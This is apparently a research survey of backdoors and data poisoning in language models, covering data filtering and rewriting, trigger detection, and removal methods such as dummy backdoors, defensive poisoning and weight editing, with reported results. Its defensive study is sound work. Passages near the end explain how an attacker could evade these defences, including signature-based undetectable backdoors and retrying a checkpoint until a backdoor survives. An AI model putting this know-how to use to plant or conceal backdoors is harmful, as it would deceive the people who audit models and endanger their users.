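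A filter can be useful in pretraining even if most of what it removes is clean. Suppose that 250 of 100 million documents are poisoned, and that a filter catches 90% of the poison but also flags 1% of the clean documents. It would flag 225 poisoned documents and about a million clean ones, far too many for people to read. The developer could delete them all and lose about 1% of the data. Only 25 poisoned documents would remain, and in the pretraining experiments even 100 were too few to implant the gibberish behaviour. The attacker would have to plant many more documents, or write poison that the filter seldom flags.

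Poison that looks harmless, like the facts about Hitler, is harder to find. Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, in *GhostBusters* (November 2026), discuss a related difficulty in distillation, which trains one model on another's answers. In earlier work by Arthur Conmy, the trained model picked up traits such as political censorship from the other model, sometimes even after researchers removed the documents that obviously showed the trait. Rosser and colleagues had more success comparing whole datasets. Using test data with poisoned and clean versions, they developed a method that identifies the planted trait without researchers specifying what to look for.

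Provenance records list where each example came from and when the developer collected it. The developer can store a cryptographic hash with each entry, a short code that no longer matches if anyone alters the example. These records make secret changes easier to detect, and a developer who finds one poisoned example can use them to trace everything else from the same source. Forethought's Plan A relies on a tamper-proof record of this kind. Provenance records can't show that an example is poisoned, and they would help less against someone who posts comments on thousands of unrelated websites.

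### Rewriting every example

A developer can have a language model reword every training example instead of deciding which ones to remove. Halloran and Bhatt (2026), in *Be Kind, Rewrite*, tested this on fine-tuning data. For each example, they retrieved the three most similar entries from a collection of harmless text. They gave the rewriting model the example and these entries, told it that an attacker had added harmful content, and asked for a safe version. They then fine-tuned only on the rewritten examples.

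The team tested five backdoors that made models comply with harmful requests. The triggers were a nonsense word at a random position, two kinds of opening phrase, and two arrangements of multiple triggers. Each dataset had 400 poisoned and 400 harmless examples. The table gives the average attack success rates as percentages.

| Defence | Llama 3.2, 1 billion | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Average |
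|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5 | 69.1 | 68.7 | 84.2 | 74.6 |
| Rewriting with harmless examples to hand | 31.2 | 30.4 | 16.5 | 44.6 | 30.7 |
| The same without the harmless examples | 45.9 | 35.6 | 28.5 | 50.8 | 40.2 |
| Plain paraphrasing | 50.3 | 37.7 | 29.1 | 47.0 | 41.0 |
| CleanGen, which replaces suspicious tokens as the model answers | 59.6 | 56.0 | 14.7 | 65.5 | 49.0 |

Plain paraphrasing, with no mention of safety, achieved about three-quarters of the full method's improvement, and may have worked mostly by breaking up the triggers. A second experiment supports this explanation. When Halloran and Bhatt fine-tuned the models on data containing 2% harmful examples without a trigger, the largest model complied with 72.0% of harmful requests. Paraphrasing the data first did not help (73.3%), whereas the full method reduced the rate to 33.4%.

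The paper also proves that harmless examples make a harmless rewrite more likely. But the proof assumes that those examples are stronger evidence of a harmless context than of a malicious one, which is close to assuming the conclusion.

Halloran and Bhatt also rewrote a clean instruction dataset, fine-tuned the same four models on it and compared them with models trained on the original dataset, using seven benchmarks. With the full method, the average score stayed the same for one model and rose by 0.4 to 2.4 points for the other three. Six of the seven benchmarks are multiple-choice, so they might not reveal a loss of detail or style in longer answers. For a small dataset, rewriting increased the total time, including training and testing, from 4.7 minutes to 6.5.

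A 30.7% success rate is still high, although half of each dataset was poisoned, far more than most outsiders could poison. Rewriting may also fail against poison that works through its meaning, such as the false claims that Graf and colleagues planted or the stated rule that worked well on the command-line agents.

### What a search of the finished model requires

*Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, a post by Hughes, Xing and colleagues, argues that nobody can find a well-made backdoor without knowing what it does. One reason is that models have countless harmless conditional behaviours. An instruction to write in Spanish changes a model's output much as a trigger would, so a search for every such link would produce endless false alarms. The other is that such a backdoor leaves no trace until its trigger appears.

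The second reason is more doubtful, since several methods have found traces of existing backdoors without requiring knowledge of the behaviour. These methods rely on other assumptions, as the table shows.

| Method | Access needed | What the searcher must know or assume |
|---|---|---|
| Trying many possible triggers | Prompts and answers | The behaviour, and roughly what form the trigger takes |
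| Working back from a suspected output | Usually the weights | The behaviour |
| Scanning for memorised poison | The weights | The trigger is a fixed phrase, and the model has memorised examples of it |
| Watching for misbehaviour with a probe | Internal activity while the model runs | What kind of activity accompanies misbehaviour |
| Comparing with another model | The weights of both | The other model is clean |

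### Trying many possible triggers

*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) considers someone who is looking for a backdoor in a downloaded model but can only send it prompts and read its answers. That person can try one phrase after another.

*ToxScreen* (2026), also by Hughes and colleagues, tests how well this works when the behaviour is known. The team built about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The behaviours included complying with harmful requests, calling harmful text safe and writing negatively about a chosen person. In one test, the team added each of about 24,000 random tokens separately to about 150 prompts, then ranked the tokens by how often they produced the behaviour. This takes about 3.6 million prompts per model.

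The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases and in the top three in 17. But the team had put it on the candidate list and tried every candidate in the position used in training. The result therefore shows that a searcher can often recognise a trigger after trying it, which is easier than finding one. A list of single tokens would not contain a long phrase and would be little use against a trigger that depends on the situation.

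In some models, so many tokens produced the behaviour that the trigger did not stand out. In one model with 4 billion parameters, the trigger ranked 345th among tokens for making the model comply with harmful requests. Hughes and colleagues point out that a model this easy to jailbreak is suspicious anyway. Some poisoned models also scored up to 10 points higher or lower than their clean counterparts on a test of truthfulness, while their scores on other benchmarks barely changed. Either sign could persuade a user to choose another model, though neither identifies the trigger.

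Triggers based on a topic may be easier to find because related topics also activate them. A backdoor trained on phrases referring to Joe Biden also responded to Donald Trump and Barack Obama, with success rates of up to 97%. A searcher who tried any prominent American politician might have found it.

### Working back from a suspected output

In the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge, the organisers planted 1,000 pairs of triggers and outputs in a language model, gave entrants the outputs and asked them to find the triggers. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) reports that the best entries scored about 0.16 for recovering the triggers, where 1 would mean recovering them all. Random sentences resembling the example triggers scored about as well. Entrants found it much easier to produce the right outputs with other inputs.

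Gradient searches still have this problem. Greedy coordinate gradient, a common method, starts with a short string and uses the model's gradients to find replacement tokens that make a chosen answer more likely. In ToxScreen, three such methods never recovered a planted trigger. They found general jailbreaks instead, because many strings can make a model comply and the search does not favour the attacker's trigger.

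Hughes and colleagues did better by measuring how an input affects the part of the model that produces refusals. Let B measure how strongly the model's internal activity points towards refusal. The mixed second derivative

$$M = \frac{\partial^2 B}{\partial \theta\,\partial x}$$

describes how a small change in the input x alters the influence of the parameters θ on B. If σ₁ is the largest factor by which M can stretch a change in the input, the score for a candidate trigger c is

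$$\rho(c) = \frac{\sigma_1(\text{prompt with } c)}{\sigma_1(\text{prompt alone})}.$$

Unlike most ordinary jailbreaks, planted triggers usually gave a low ratio, as though they bypassed the refusal mechanism. Combining this ratio with the measure of refusal recovered 42% of the triggers, while the two gradient searches tested alongside it recovered none. The method still needs a list of candidates and a known behaviour.

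Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover triggers that consist of an idea, such as the year being 2028, instead of a particular string. They found changes to the model's internal activity that produced the known bad behaviour without the trigger. They then compared these changes with features they could interpret, to work out what the trigger was about. The approach worked on simple backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

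### Scanning for memorised poison

Microsoft's scanner is the best-documented attempt to find triggers without knowing what behaviour they cause. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, noticed that models with backdoors tend to memorise their poisoned examples. When they gave such a model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, it often wrote out a complete poisoned example, including the trigger.

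The scanner does this with 510 different settings for how the model chooses its words. It then looks for fragments that recur in the outputs, using a technique that biologists use to find patterns in DNA, and tests each fragment as a possible trigger. One test uses the model's attention heads. For a candidate of X tokens followed by a prompt, N tokens in all, the scanner computes

$$\frac{1}{(N-X)X}\sum_{i=X+1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{X}\bar{A}_{ij},$$

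where $\bar{A}_{ij}$ is how much position i draws on position j, averaged over the heads. A low value means that the prompt's tokens draw little on the candidate, which is typical of a trigger. The scanner also checks whether the candidate makes the model's output more predictable and very different from its usual answer.

The scanner doesn't have to find the whole trigger. In one model with 270 million parameters, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time, although other models needed more of it.

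AI News reports that the scanner found the backdoor in 36 of 41 models trained to give a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 21%, by the same reasoning as the rule of three, which would be a serious problem for anyone scanning thousands of public models. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the scanner also recovered a working trigger in most of the six models whose triggered behaviour was writing insecure code, which varies from prompt to prompt.

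Microsoft tested models of up to 14 billion parameters and recommends the scanner as one defence among several. The scanner may miss other kinds of backdoor, such as those that model owners plant as fingerprints. The method also assumes the attacker planted the backdoor through supervised fine-tuning, so its results may not apply to backdoors from poisoned web pages used in pretraining. Li and colleagues found that defences designed for one phase of fine-tuning rarely work against attacks from another.

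Not every backdoor leaves memorised examples to find. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tried the scanner's first step on a backdoor of their own, and only 1 of 512 outputs was related to the backdoor.

### Reading internal activity

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. Researchers can build one by averaging the activity for each of two contrasting sets of texts and subtracting one average from the other. The result is a direction d, and the probe scores new activity h as d · h. Anthropic built probes for models with known backdoors, using pairs of opposite answers to general questions such as whether the model was doing something dangerous. The probes' AUROC for predicting when the models were about to misbehave was above 99%, meaning that a randomly chosen case of misbehaviour had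 a more than 99% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen normal case.

Such a probe can work even when nobody knows the trigger, but it can't detect anything until the trigger appears. It could therefore raise an alarm while a model is in use, but it can't find a dormant backdoor by itself. The probes may also not work on other models, or against an attacker who trains a backdoor to evade them.

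If a direction d reveals misbehaviour, pushing the model's activity h the opposite way might prevent it. This is called steering, and it replaces h with h + αd, where α sets the strength and sign of the push. Harabor, Ye and colleagues tested steering in *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026) on 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion parameters. They were concerned about the more than 9,000 public models whose uploaders advertise having removed the model's refusals. Removing refusals already changes a model's weights, so a user can't easily tell whether the uploader also added a backdoor.

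Steering along a direction built from Anthropic's six probe questions worked no better than steering in random directions. No single steering intervention switched off the backdoor across a family of models without breaking them. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a user looking for an unknown backdoor would not have the trigger needed to build it. Harabor and colleagues warn that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage that steering does to written answers.

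The failure is consistent with the probe results, because a direction can indicate that a backdoor is active without controlling it, as Antoun and colleagues found in the language-switching models.

#### Comparing with another model

Another way to find unusual activity is to compare the suspect model with a clean one. Haselhorst and colleagues fine-tune a clean model to reproduce the suspect's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so the clean model learns to imitate everything except the backdoor. The score for a new prompt x is the remaining difference, added up over the layers l:

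$$s(x) = \sum_l \big\lVert h_l^{\text{clean}}(x) - h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x) \big\rVert.$$

A person then reads the prompts with the highest scores and looks for a common theme. The exact trigger doesn't have to be among them, because related prompts often score highly too.

The team scored 518 groups of prompts for each model and measured how near the top the relevant groups ranked, with 1 being a perfect ranking. Results for eight models with backdoors ranged from 0.40 to 0.91, compared with 0.17 to 0.31 for a random order. The lowest result was for a backdoor triggered by a fixed string, which may have few related prompts. The test somewhat favoured the method because the team deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain them.

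*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compares each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. This helped auditors find hidden behaviours, including backdoors. The method suits a downloaded model whose original is public, but if the poison entered during pretraining, the original has the backdoor too. Haselhorst and colleagues' method can use a clean model from a different family, which partly avoids this problem.

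An attacker who expects such comparisons can train the poisoned model to resemble a clean one internally. In ToxScreen, this reduced the average success rate of backdoors that disable refusals to about 9%, from 39% with ordinary training. Backdoors that made the model's tone negative still worked about 68% of the time, excluding the largest model, which the training ruined. When Haselhorst and colleagues tried to hide a backdoor from their own method, the backdoor also became weaker.

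### Backdoors that provably cannot be found

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that some backdoors are impossible to detect in any reasonable amount of time, given standard assumptions in cryptography. One construction uses a digital signature, a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The attacker takes a normal model f and builds

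$$\tilde f(x) = \begin{cases} \text{the attacker's output} & \text{if } x \text{ contains a valid signature,} \\ f(x) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A tester who can only send inputs would have to forge a signature to find an input on which the two models differ. Even someone who has seen several working triggers can't make a new one. But a tester who can read the weights might notice the part of the model that checks signatures.

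The other construction stays hidden even from someone who inspects the weights and the training data, but the proof covers only certain simple networks. In the main example, the first layer consists of random numbers, and training adjusts only what comes after it. The attacker draws those numbers from a distribution with a hidden pattern, then trains the network honestly on clean data. Distinguishing these numbers from truly random ones would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is intractable.

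Both proofs concern an adversary who builds or trains the model, such as a company hired to train it or the publisher of a checkpoint. Someone who only supplies data can't insert a signature checker or choose the network's random numbers. That person depends on ordinary training to learn the backdoor from examples, and the experiments with ten-part triggers showed that ordinary training learns such exact rules badly.

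## Removing triggered behaviours that nobody has found

A defender can't train a model to respond well to a trigger they haven't found. But backdoors often share parts of the model with other behaviours, so training that changes those parts can weaken a backdoor even when its trigger is unknown. Several recent methods try to do this deliberately, most of them by planting more backdoors.

### The dummy backdoor

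Iwahana and colleagues implant a dummy backdoor and then train it out again. The defender picks a trigger $t_d$ and fine-tunes the model on

$$D_{\text{dummy}} = \{(g(x_i, t_d),\, y_i^{*})\},$$

where $g(x_i, t_d)$ is a prompt with the dummy trigger applied and $y_i^{*}$ is an answer of the kind the attacker is thought to want, such as compliance with a harmful request. The defender also includes harmful requests without the trigger, paired with refusals, so that the model doesn't become compliant in general. Next, the defender fine-tunes the model on

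$$D_{\text{removal}} = \{(g(x_i, t_d),\, \hat{y}_i)\},$$

which pairs prompts containing the same trigger with good answers $\hat{y}_i$. In the main experiments each of these sets had 200 examples.

Someone training a model on data they don't trust can mix the dummy examples into that data, and someone who has downloaded a finished model can implant the dummy afterwards. The removal step is the same in both cases.

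The method depends on the dummy and the unknown backdoor working in similar ways inside the model. To test this, the team measured how each trigger changes the model's internal activity. If $h_\ell(x)$ is the activity at layer ℓ for prompt x, the average change over a set of prompts D is

$$\text{TAC}_\ell(t) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\big[h_\ell(g(x,t)) - h_\ell(x)\big].$$

The team used cosine similarity to compare the trigger-activated changes (TACs) for two triggers. From the middle layers onwards, the similarity was 0.8 to 1.0 for triggers of the same form, such as two writing styles, and 0.6 to 0.8 for triggers of different forms.

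Both triggers make the model write similar answers, which could by itself make the activity similar. Two results count against this explanation, though both come from very small samples. For four of 99 prompts, the two triggers produced clearly different answers, and the similarity in activity was still high. For another 16 prompts, a jailbreak produced nearly the same answers as the triggers, but the change in activity it caused was less similar to the triggers' changes than those were to each other.

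The table gives attack success rates for the unknown backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in per cent.

| Unknown trigger | Downloaded model, before the defence | Downloaded model, after | Dummy mixed into the training data, before removal | Dummy mixed into the training data, after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningless word | 83.84 | 1.01 | 76.77 | 1.01 |
| Shakespearean style | 92.93 | 7.07 | 89.90 | 2.02 |
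| Sentence structure | 77.78 | 2.02 | 69.70 | 0.00 |

Ordinary refusal training had left these backdoors working on 24% to 88% of requests. The dummy method did about as well on models from two other families, and on versions of Qwen2.5 with 14 and 32 billion parameters, where no backdoor worked on more than about 3% of requests. Treating a downloaded model took less than nine minutes on one graphics processor. Llama's helpfulness score rose slightly, but a downloaded Mistral model's score fell from about 4.6 out of 10 to between 4.0 and 4.2.

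One dummy could also remove several backdoors at once. The team planted all three unknown backdoors in the same Llama model, and the dummy reduced their success rates from 83%, 96% and 66% to 0%, 3% and 0%. However, all three made the model comply with harmful requests, so this tested three triggers for one behaviour.

Some of the starting rates may overstate how much of the misbehaviour came from a backdoor. In one set of experiments, the dummy trigger was a biblical writing style. Before the team implanted it, the poisoned Llama models already failed to refuse 82% to 86% of harmful requests written in that style, even when their planted trigger was a meaningless word. The rewriting may confuse the model, and the keyword search would count its confused answers as successful attacks. Part of the improvement may therefore come from teaching the model to refuse oddly worded requests. A useful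 control would skip the implanting step and only train the model to refuse requests that contain the dummy trigger.

### When the behaviours differ

The method also worked on other behaviours when the dummy matched them. After the team removed a dummy that caused wrong answers in mathematics, Llama's accuracy on questions containing the unknown trigger rose from 2% to 70.5%, compared with 72% on questions without a trigger. In Mistral, the success rate of backdoors that put an insult at the start of each answer fell to 3% or less, but the dummy used the same insult as the unknown backdoor.

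Removing a dummy backdoor did not reliably remove an unknown one when their behaviours differed. The team used the insult as the dummy behaviour and compliance with harmful requests as the unknown one. Removing the dummy lowered the unknown backdoor's success rate from 80% to 62% in Llama and from 83% to 48% in Qwen, but left it at about 83% in Mistral. Both triggers were meaningless strings, so similar triggers were not enough for removal to carry over. In the earlier experiments, removal carried over between very different triggers when the behaviour was the same.

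The defender therefore has to know what kind of behaviour to expect. Iwahana and colleagues suggest implanting several dummies to cover different kinds, but they call the possible kinds "essentially unbounded", because a language model can produce almost any text.

### Eight backdoors in one model

*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* gives a broader picture of when removal carries over. The researchers used six models with about 1 to 8 billion parameters and eight backdoors, two of each of four kinds:

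- switching to French or German
- describing something in a positive or negative way
- writing a fixed sentence that gives the model's name as Bob or Alice
- writing in capitals or in lower case.

The two Gaperon models already had the language backdoors from pretraining, so the researchers added only the other six. A few backdoors never worked reliably, mostly the capitalisation ones in the smaller models.

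For each backdoor, the researchers trained a separate copy of the model to ignore that one trigger, then tested whether the other backdoors still worked. The same amount of training on clean text had removed none of them, so any other backdoors that disappeared did so because of the removal training.

In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing the German backdoor or either of the capitalisation backdoors also suppressed the French one. Most such effects were mutual, except those involving the fixed-sentence backdoors. These still worked nearly every time after the researchers removed backdoors of other kinds, although removing a fixed-sentence backdoor weakened some of the others. Even the Bob and Alice backdoors did not affect each other equally.

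*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* offers a tentative explanation. Producing a fixed sentence may rely on a broader or sturdier mechanism than changing how the model writes, which is what the other backdoors do. Training away the fixed-sentence backdoor would then disturb parts that the other backdoors need, but training away the others would not disturb enough of its mechanism to remove it.

Removal also carried over between stages of training. In the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model, removing either language backdoor planted in pretraining weakened the lower-case backdoor added later, and removing the lower-case backdoor weakened both language backdoors. This is encouraging for a defender who has to add a dummy backdoor long after an attacker poisoned the web text.

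#### Measuring the distance between two removals

The researchers explain the pattern with a measure called Cross Activation Shift Distance. It compares the effect of removing some other backdoor b′ with the effect of removing backdoor b itself, using texts that contain b's trigger. For every attention head and every block of neurons in the model, they measure how far the removal training moved that component's activity. This gives a list of numbers for each removal, and the distance is the sum of the differences between the two lists:

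$$\text{CASD}_{b',b} = \sum_{\ell}\big|\bar d^{(\ell)}_{b'} - \bar d^{(\ell)}_{b}\big|, \qquad \bar d^{(\ell)}_{b'} = \frac{1}{|D_b|}\sum_{x \in D_b}\delta\big(h^{(\ell)}_{0}(x),\, h^{(\ell)}_{b'}(x)\big).$$

Here ℓ runs over the components, $D_b$ is the set of texts containing b's trigger, $h_0$ is the activity of the poisoned model, and $h_{b'}$ is its activity after b′ is removed. The function δ is usually the cosine distance. A small total means that removing b′ changed the model's response to b's trigger about as much, and in about the same places, as removing b did.

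The distance closely tracked the remaining attack success rate. Their rank correlation, which would be 1 if the two always rose and fell together, averaged between 0.88 and 0.95 in the four Llama and Qwen models and was about 0.7 in the Gaperon models. The relationship looked more like a threshold than a straight line. In the larger Llama model, the French backdoor worked almost every time at high distances, and the removals that suppressed it were those that ended below about 300.

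Part of this correlation is to be expected, because once a model stops switching to French after the trigger, its activity is bound to look more like that of a model trained directly not to switch. The measure also records how far each component moved but not in which direction. It can't be used on an unknown backdoor, since calculating it requires both the trigger and a model from which the backdoor has already been removed.

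#### Triggers of the same form

All eight triggers were sequences of three unusual words. The researchers point out that the models may have partly learned to ignore any such sequence. That can't be the full explanation, because the fixed sentences had the same kind of trigger and survived.

In one small test, the researchers replaced the trigger for positive descriptions with ten owl emojis. Removing this backdoor noticeably weakened the French one, but removing the French one had little effect on the emoji one. They attribute the weak result to their choice of backdoors, which had not affected each other strongly in the main experiment. So there is still little evidence about how much removing one backdoor weakens another when both the behaviour and the form of trigger differ.

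### Merging backdoors before removing them

A defender who doesn't know the attacker's behaviour could try to make the model treat all triggers alike. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, call this defensive poisoning. The defender adds four triggers while fine-tuning a model on a suspect dataset, each to 1% of the examples, and pairs each trigger with its own string of random words. This is meant to make the model form one general association between triggers and strange answers, which would include the attacker's backdoor.

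The defender then breaks this association using 128 clean examples, few enough to check by hand. The loss for this stage is

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{CE}(x,y) - \lambda \log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x_d)}{\pi_\theta(y_d \mid x_d)}\right).$$

CE is the ordinary training loss on a clean prompt x and its answer y. The prompt $x_d$ is x with a defender's trigger added, and $y_d$ is the string of random words. The function σ rises with the ratio inside it, so the second term rewards the model for preferring the normal answer when a trigger is present. The constant λ, set to 0.1, is the weight on the second term.

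Kim and Lee tested backdoors that made a model insult the user or refuse to answer. They tried each behaviour with four forms of trigger on two models, and the 16 resulting attacks worked 36% to 96% of the time. The defence brought every rate below 4%. Fine-tuning on the 128 clean examples alone left ten of the 16 attacks working about 70% of the time or more. The defence also caused some loss of ability. The larger model, Qwen3-8B, properly followed 77% to 89% of ordinary instructions after the defence, compared with 90% for a version that had never been poisoned.

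The evidence that the backdoors merged is mixed. The attacker's trigger sometimes produced the defender's random words, and the defender's triggers sometimes produced the attacker's behaviour. The internal changes caused by the two kinds of trigger overlapped by about 25% for insults and 37% for refusals, compared with 0.1% or less for random directions. But when the attacker's trigger was an inserted word or sentence, the changes caused by a harmless insertion overlapped with the attacker's about as much as those caused by the defender's triggers. The defender's triggers had a clearly higher overlap only when the attacker's trigger was a way of rewriting the whole prompt.

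The number of triggers the defender used made a large difference. The table gives attack success rates in per cent for the insulting backdoors in a 1.7-billion-parameter model.

| Defender's triggers | Attacker inserts a word | Attacker uses a sentence structure | Attacker inserts a sentence | Attacker uses a rewriting style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 99.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 0.5 |
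| 4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 78.9 | 81.7 | 97.2 | 38.5 |

The defence missed the sentence-structure trigger entirely when it used one dummy trigger, and failed against all of the attacker's triggers when it used six. Kim and Lee suspect that so many dummies taught the model to respond specially to anything odd in a prompt, which made it more sensitive to the attacker's trigger. The result comes from a single small model, but it suggests that implanting dozens of dummies could make the defence worse.

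The success of random words here is hard to reconcile with the failure of the mismatched dummy in the other study. Defensive poisoning may have been tested on behaviours that were easier to remove, possibly because a model has to override its refusals when it complies with a harmful request, but not when it insults someone or refuses needlessly. Testing both methods on the same poisoned models would help to settle this.

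### Retraining or editing the weights

Sivapiromrat and colleagues, the Cambridge team that put three triggers into one model, also tried to repair a poisoned model by retraining only part of it. They compared the weights of a clean and a poisoned 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The weights differed most in the embeddings and in the early MLP layers, the blocks of neurons that process each position in a text separately. The team reset selected parts of the poisoned model to their values before the poisoned fine-tuning, then retrained those parts on the same data without the poison.

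| Part retrained | Share of all parameters | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 90.29% |
| Embeddings only | 12.26% | 86.61% |
| Late MLP layers (7–27) | 49.35% | 49.25% |
| Early MLP layers (0–20) | 49.35% | 34.46% |
| All MLP layers | 65.80% | 26.81% |
| The whole model | 100% | 22.56% |

About 20% of the answers would have counted as successes even without a backdoor, so retraining the whole model removed nearly all of the backdoor's effect. The early and late groups share 14 layers, so the 15-percentage-point gap between them comes from the seven layers at each end.

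A defender can use the method without knowing the trigger, but needs the original weights and a copy of the training data without the poison. A defender who has both can get a better result by retraining the whole model, so the method's main benefit is that it uses less computation. Resetting the weights was necessary, because the model did not recover properly when the team retrained the poisoned weights without resetting them first.

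Other methods use simulated backdoors to measure how poisoning changes a model's weights. In *Plato's Form*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) train pairs of models that differ only in whether their training data was poisoned, and subtract one model's weights from the other's. They combine many of these differences into prototypes, choose the prototype that best matches how fine-tuning changed the suspect model's weights, and suppress the matching part of that change in the later layers. They report attack success rates below 10% and a loss of less than 3% in ordinary performance. A defender can reuse the prototypes on many models without further training.

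These figures come from the methods' own developers. In *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) independently tested a related method, BD-VAX, which also implants several synthetic backdoors and looks for the weights they have in common. They tried six attacks on each of two 4-billion-parameter models. After BD-VAX, the attacks' average success rates were 37.6% and 27.8%, compared with 69% and 65% after fine-tuning on clean data, but BD-VAX's results varied widely between attacks. They did not test the dummy-backdoor method or defensive poisoning, so it's unknown whether those would do better.

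Their own method, NEEDLE, brought the averages down to 1.7% and 5.0%, but it needs the trigger. It finds the direction b in which the trigger pushes the model's activity and edits each weight matrix W in the middle and later layers so that it no longer writes anything in that direction:

$$W' = W - \frac{u\,(b^\top W)}{\lVert u \rVert^2}, \qquad u = (I - RR^\top)\,b.$$

R contains four directions that the model uses to refuse harmful requests, and u is the part of b that lies outside them. Using u leaves the matrix's output along the refusal directions unchanged. Removing a backdoor can still damage a model's safeguards. In one of the models, the share of harmful requests it answered rose by 14 percentage points when the team simply deleted b, and by about 6 points with the full method.

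The methods also differ in what a defender must have before starting.

| Method | What the defender needs | Attack success rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Dummy backdoor (Iwahana and colleagues) | The weights and the kind of behaviour to expect | 0% to 7% with a matching dummy, 48% to 84% with a mismatched one |
| Defensive poisoning (Kim and Lee) | Control of the fine-tuning and 128 clean examples | Below 4% with four triggers in the main tests |
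| Selective retraining (Sivapiromrat and colleagues) | The original weights and the training data without the poison | 27% for all MLP layers, where about 20% is normal |
| Prototypes (Chen and colleagues) | The weights before and after fine-tuning, and many simulated backdoors | Below 10% |
| BD-VAX, as tested by Kim and colleagues | The weights and some clean data | 28% and 38% on average |

### Would one dummy per kind be enough?

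The dummy method is promising against an attacker who plants a hundred triggers for the same behaviour. One dummy removed three backdoors with very different triggers, and nothing in that result suggests that a fourth would have survived. Many varied behaviours are much harder to remove, because the defender has to decide which of them count as the same kind.

The categories people would use for triggered behaviours may not match how the model works. Most people would group the Bob and Alice sentences together and separate French from capital letters. In the eight-backdoor experiments, though, removal carried over well between languages and capitalisation but unevenly between Bob and Alice. A defender who made a dummy for "fixed sentences" might therefore remove some fixed-sentence behaviours and leave others.

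The kind of task used in training matters too. One comparison method that Kim and colleagues tested puts the known trigger into general instructions and trains the model to answer normally. After this training, a backdoor that made the model insert a secret key into computer code still worked on 84% to 92% of coding requests. The model probably answered the general instructions normally already, with or without the trigger, so the training had little to correct. A dummy of the right kind could fail for the same reason if the defender tried it only on tasks where the backdoor has no effect.

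Dummies of the wrong kind might still help if there were enough of them. Let $r_{ik}$ be the chance that training out dummy k also removes backdoor i. If these chances were independent, the expected number of surviving backdoors would be

$$S = \sum_i \prod_k (1 - r_{ik}).$$

If a model had 100 backdoors and each mismatched dummy had an independent 20% chance of removing each one, ten dummies would leave about 11 backdoors. But if 20 of the backdoors respond to any dummy and the other 80 respond to none, each dummy would still have a 20% average success rate, and ten dummies would leave 80. The fixed sentences, which survived the removal of every other kind, suggest that at least some behaviours are closer to the second case. They also resemble one of the more harmful behaviours that researchers have implanted, the fixed command in command-line agents.

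Adding more dummies also has drawbacks. Each dummy briefly teaches the model to misbehave, and removing it may leave traces. After the mismatched insult dummy had been added and then removed, Mistral complied with 15% of plain harmful requests, up from 5% before the removal step.

### How would anyone know that the tail was gone?

The disappearance of the dummy is poor evidence that the treatment has also removed the unknown backdoor. In the experiments with mismatched behaviours, the dummy's success rate fell to 2% or less in all three models, while the unknown backdoor still worked on about half of the requests or more.

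A better check would be to implant extra backdoors and not train against them. If they disappeared when the defender removed the dummies, similar backdoors probably would too. The eight-backdoor study is in effect a small version of this test, and it showed that the fixed sentences were a weak point. If 20 test backdoors all disappeared, a defender could be 95% confident that fewer than about 14% of similar backdoors would survive. Lowering that limit to 5% would take 59 test backdoors, and lowering it to 1% would take about 300.

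That confidence applies only to backdoors resembling those the defender thought to test, and an attacker has every reason to choose something different. It also depends on the backdoors surviving or disappearing independently, which is doubtful when they share parts of the model. The defender would also have to remove the test backdoors before release, and having so many of them might change the model enough to affect the result.

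Neither of the two main studies tested an attacker who had prepared for the defence. Iwahana and colleagues argue that preparing would be difficult because the attacker doesn't control the removal and may have to deliver the model before the defender has chosen a dummy. But they accept that an attacker might build a backdoor whose internal changes are unlike those of a typical dummy. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* raises the same possibility. Chen and colleagues tested attackers who knew about their defence and report that it still worked.

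The publisher of a checkpoint could make a backdoor that survives a published defence by implanting one, running the defence on a copy of the model, and trying again until a backdoor survives. Someone who can only post text on the web could still try to evade the defence by choosing an unusual behaviour, or by practising on a small open model and hoping the result carries over to a larger one.
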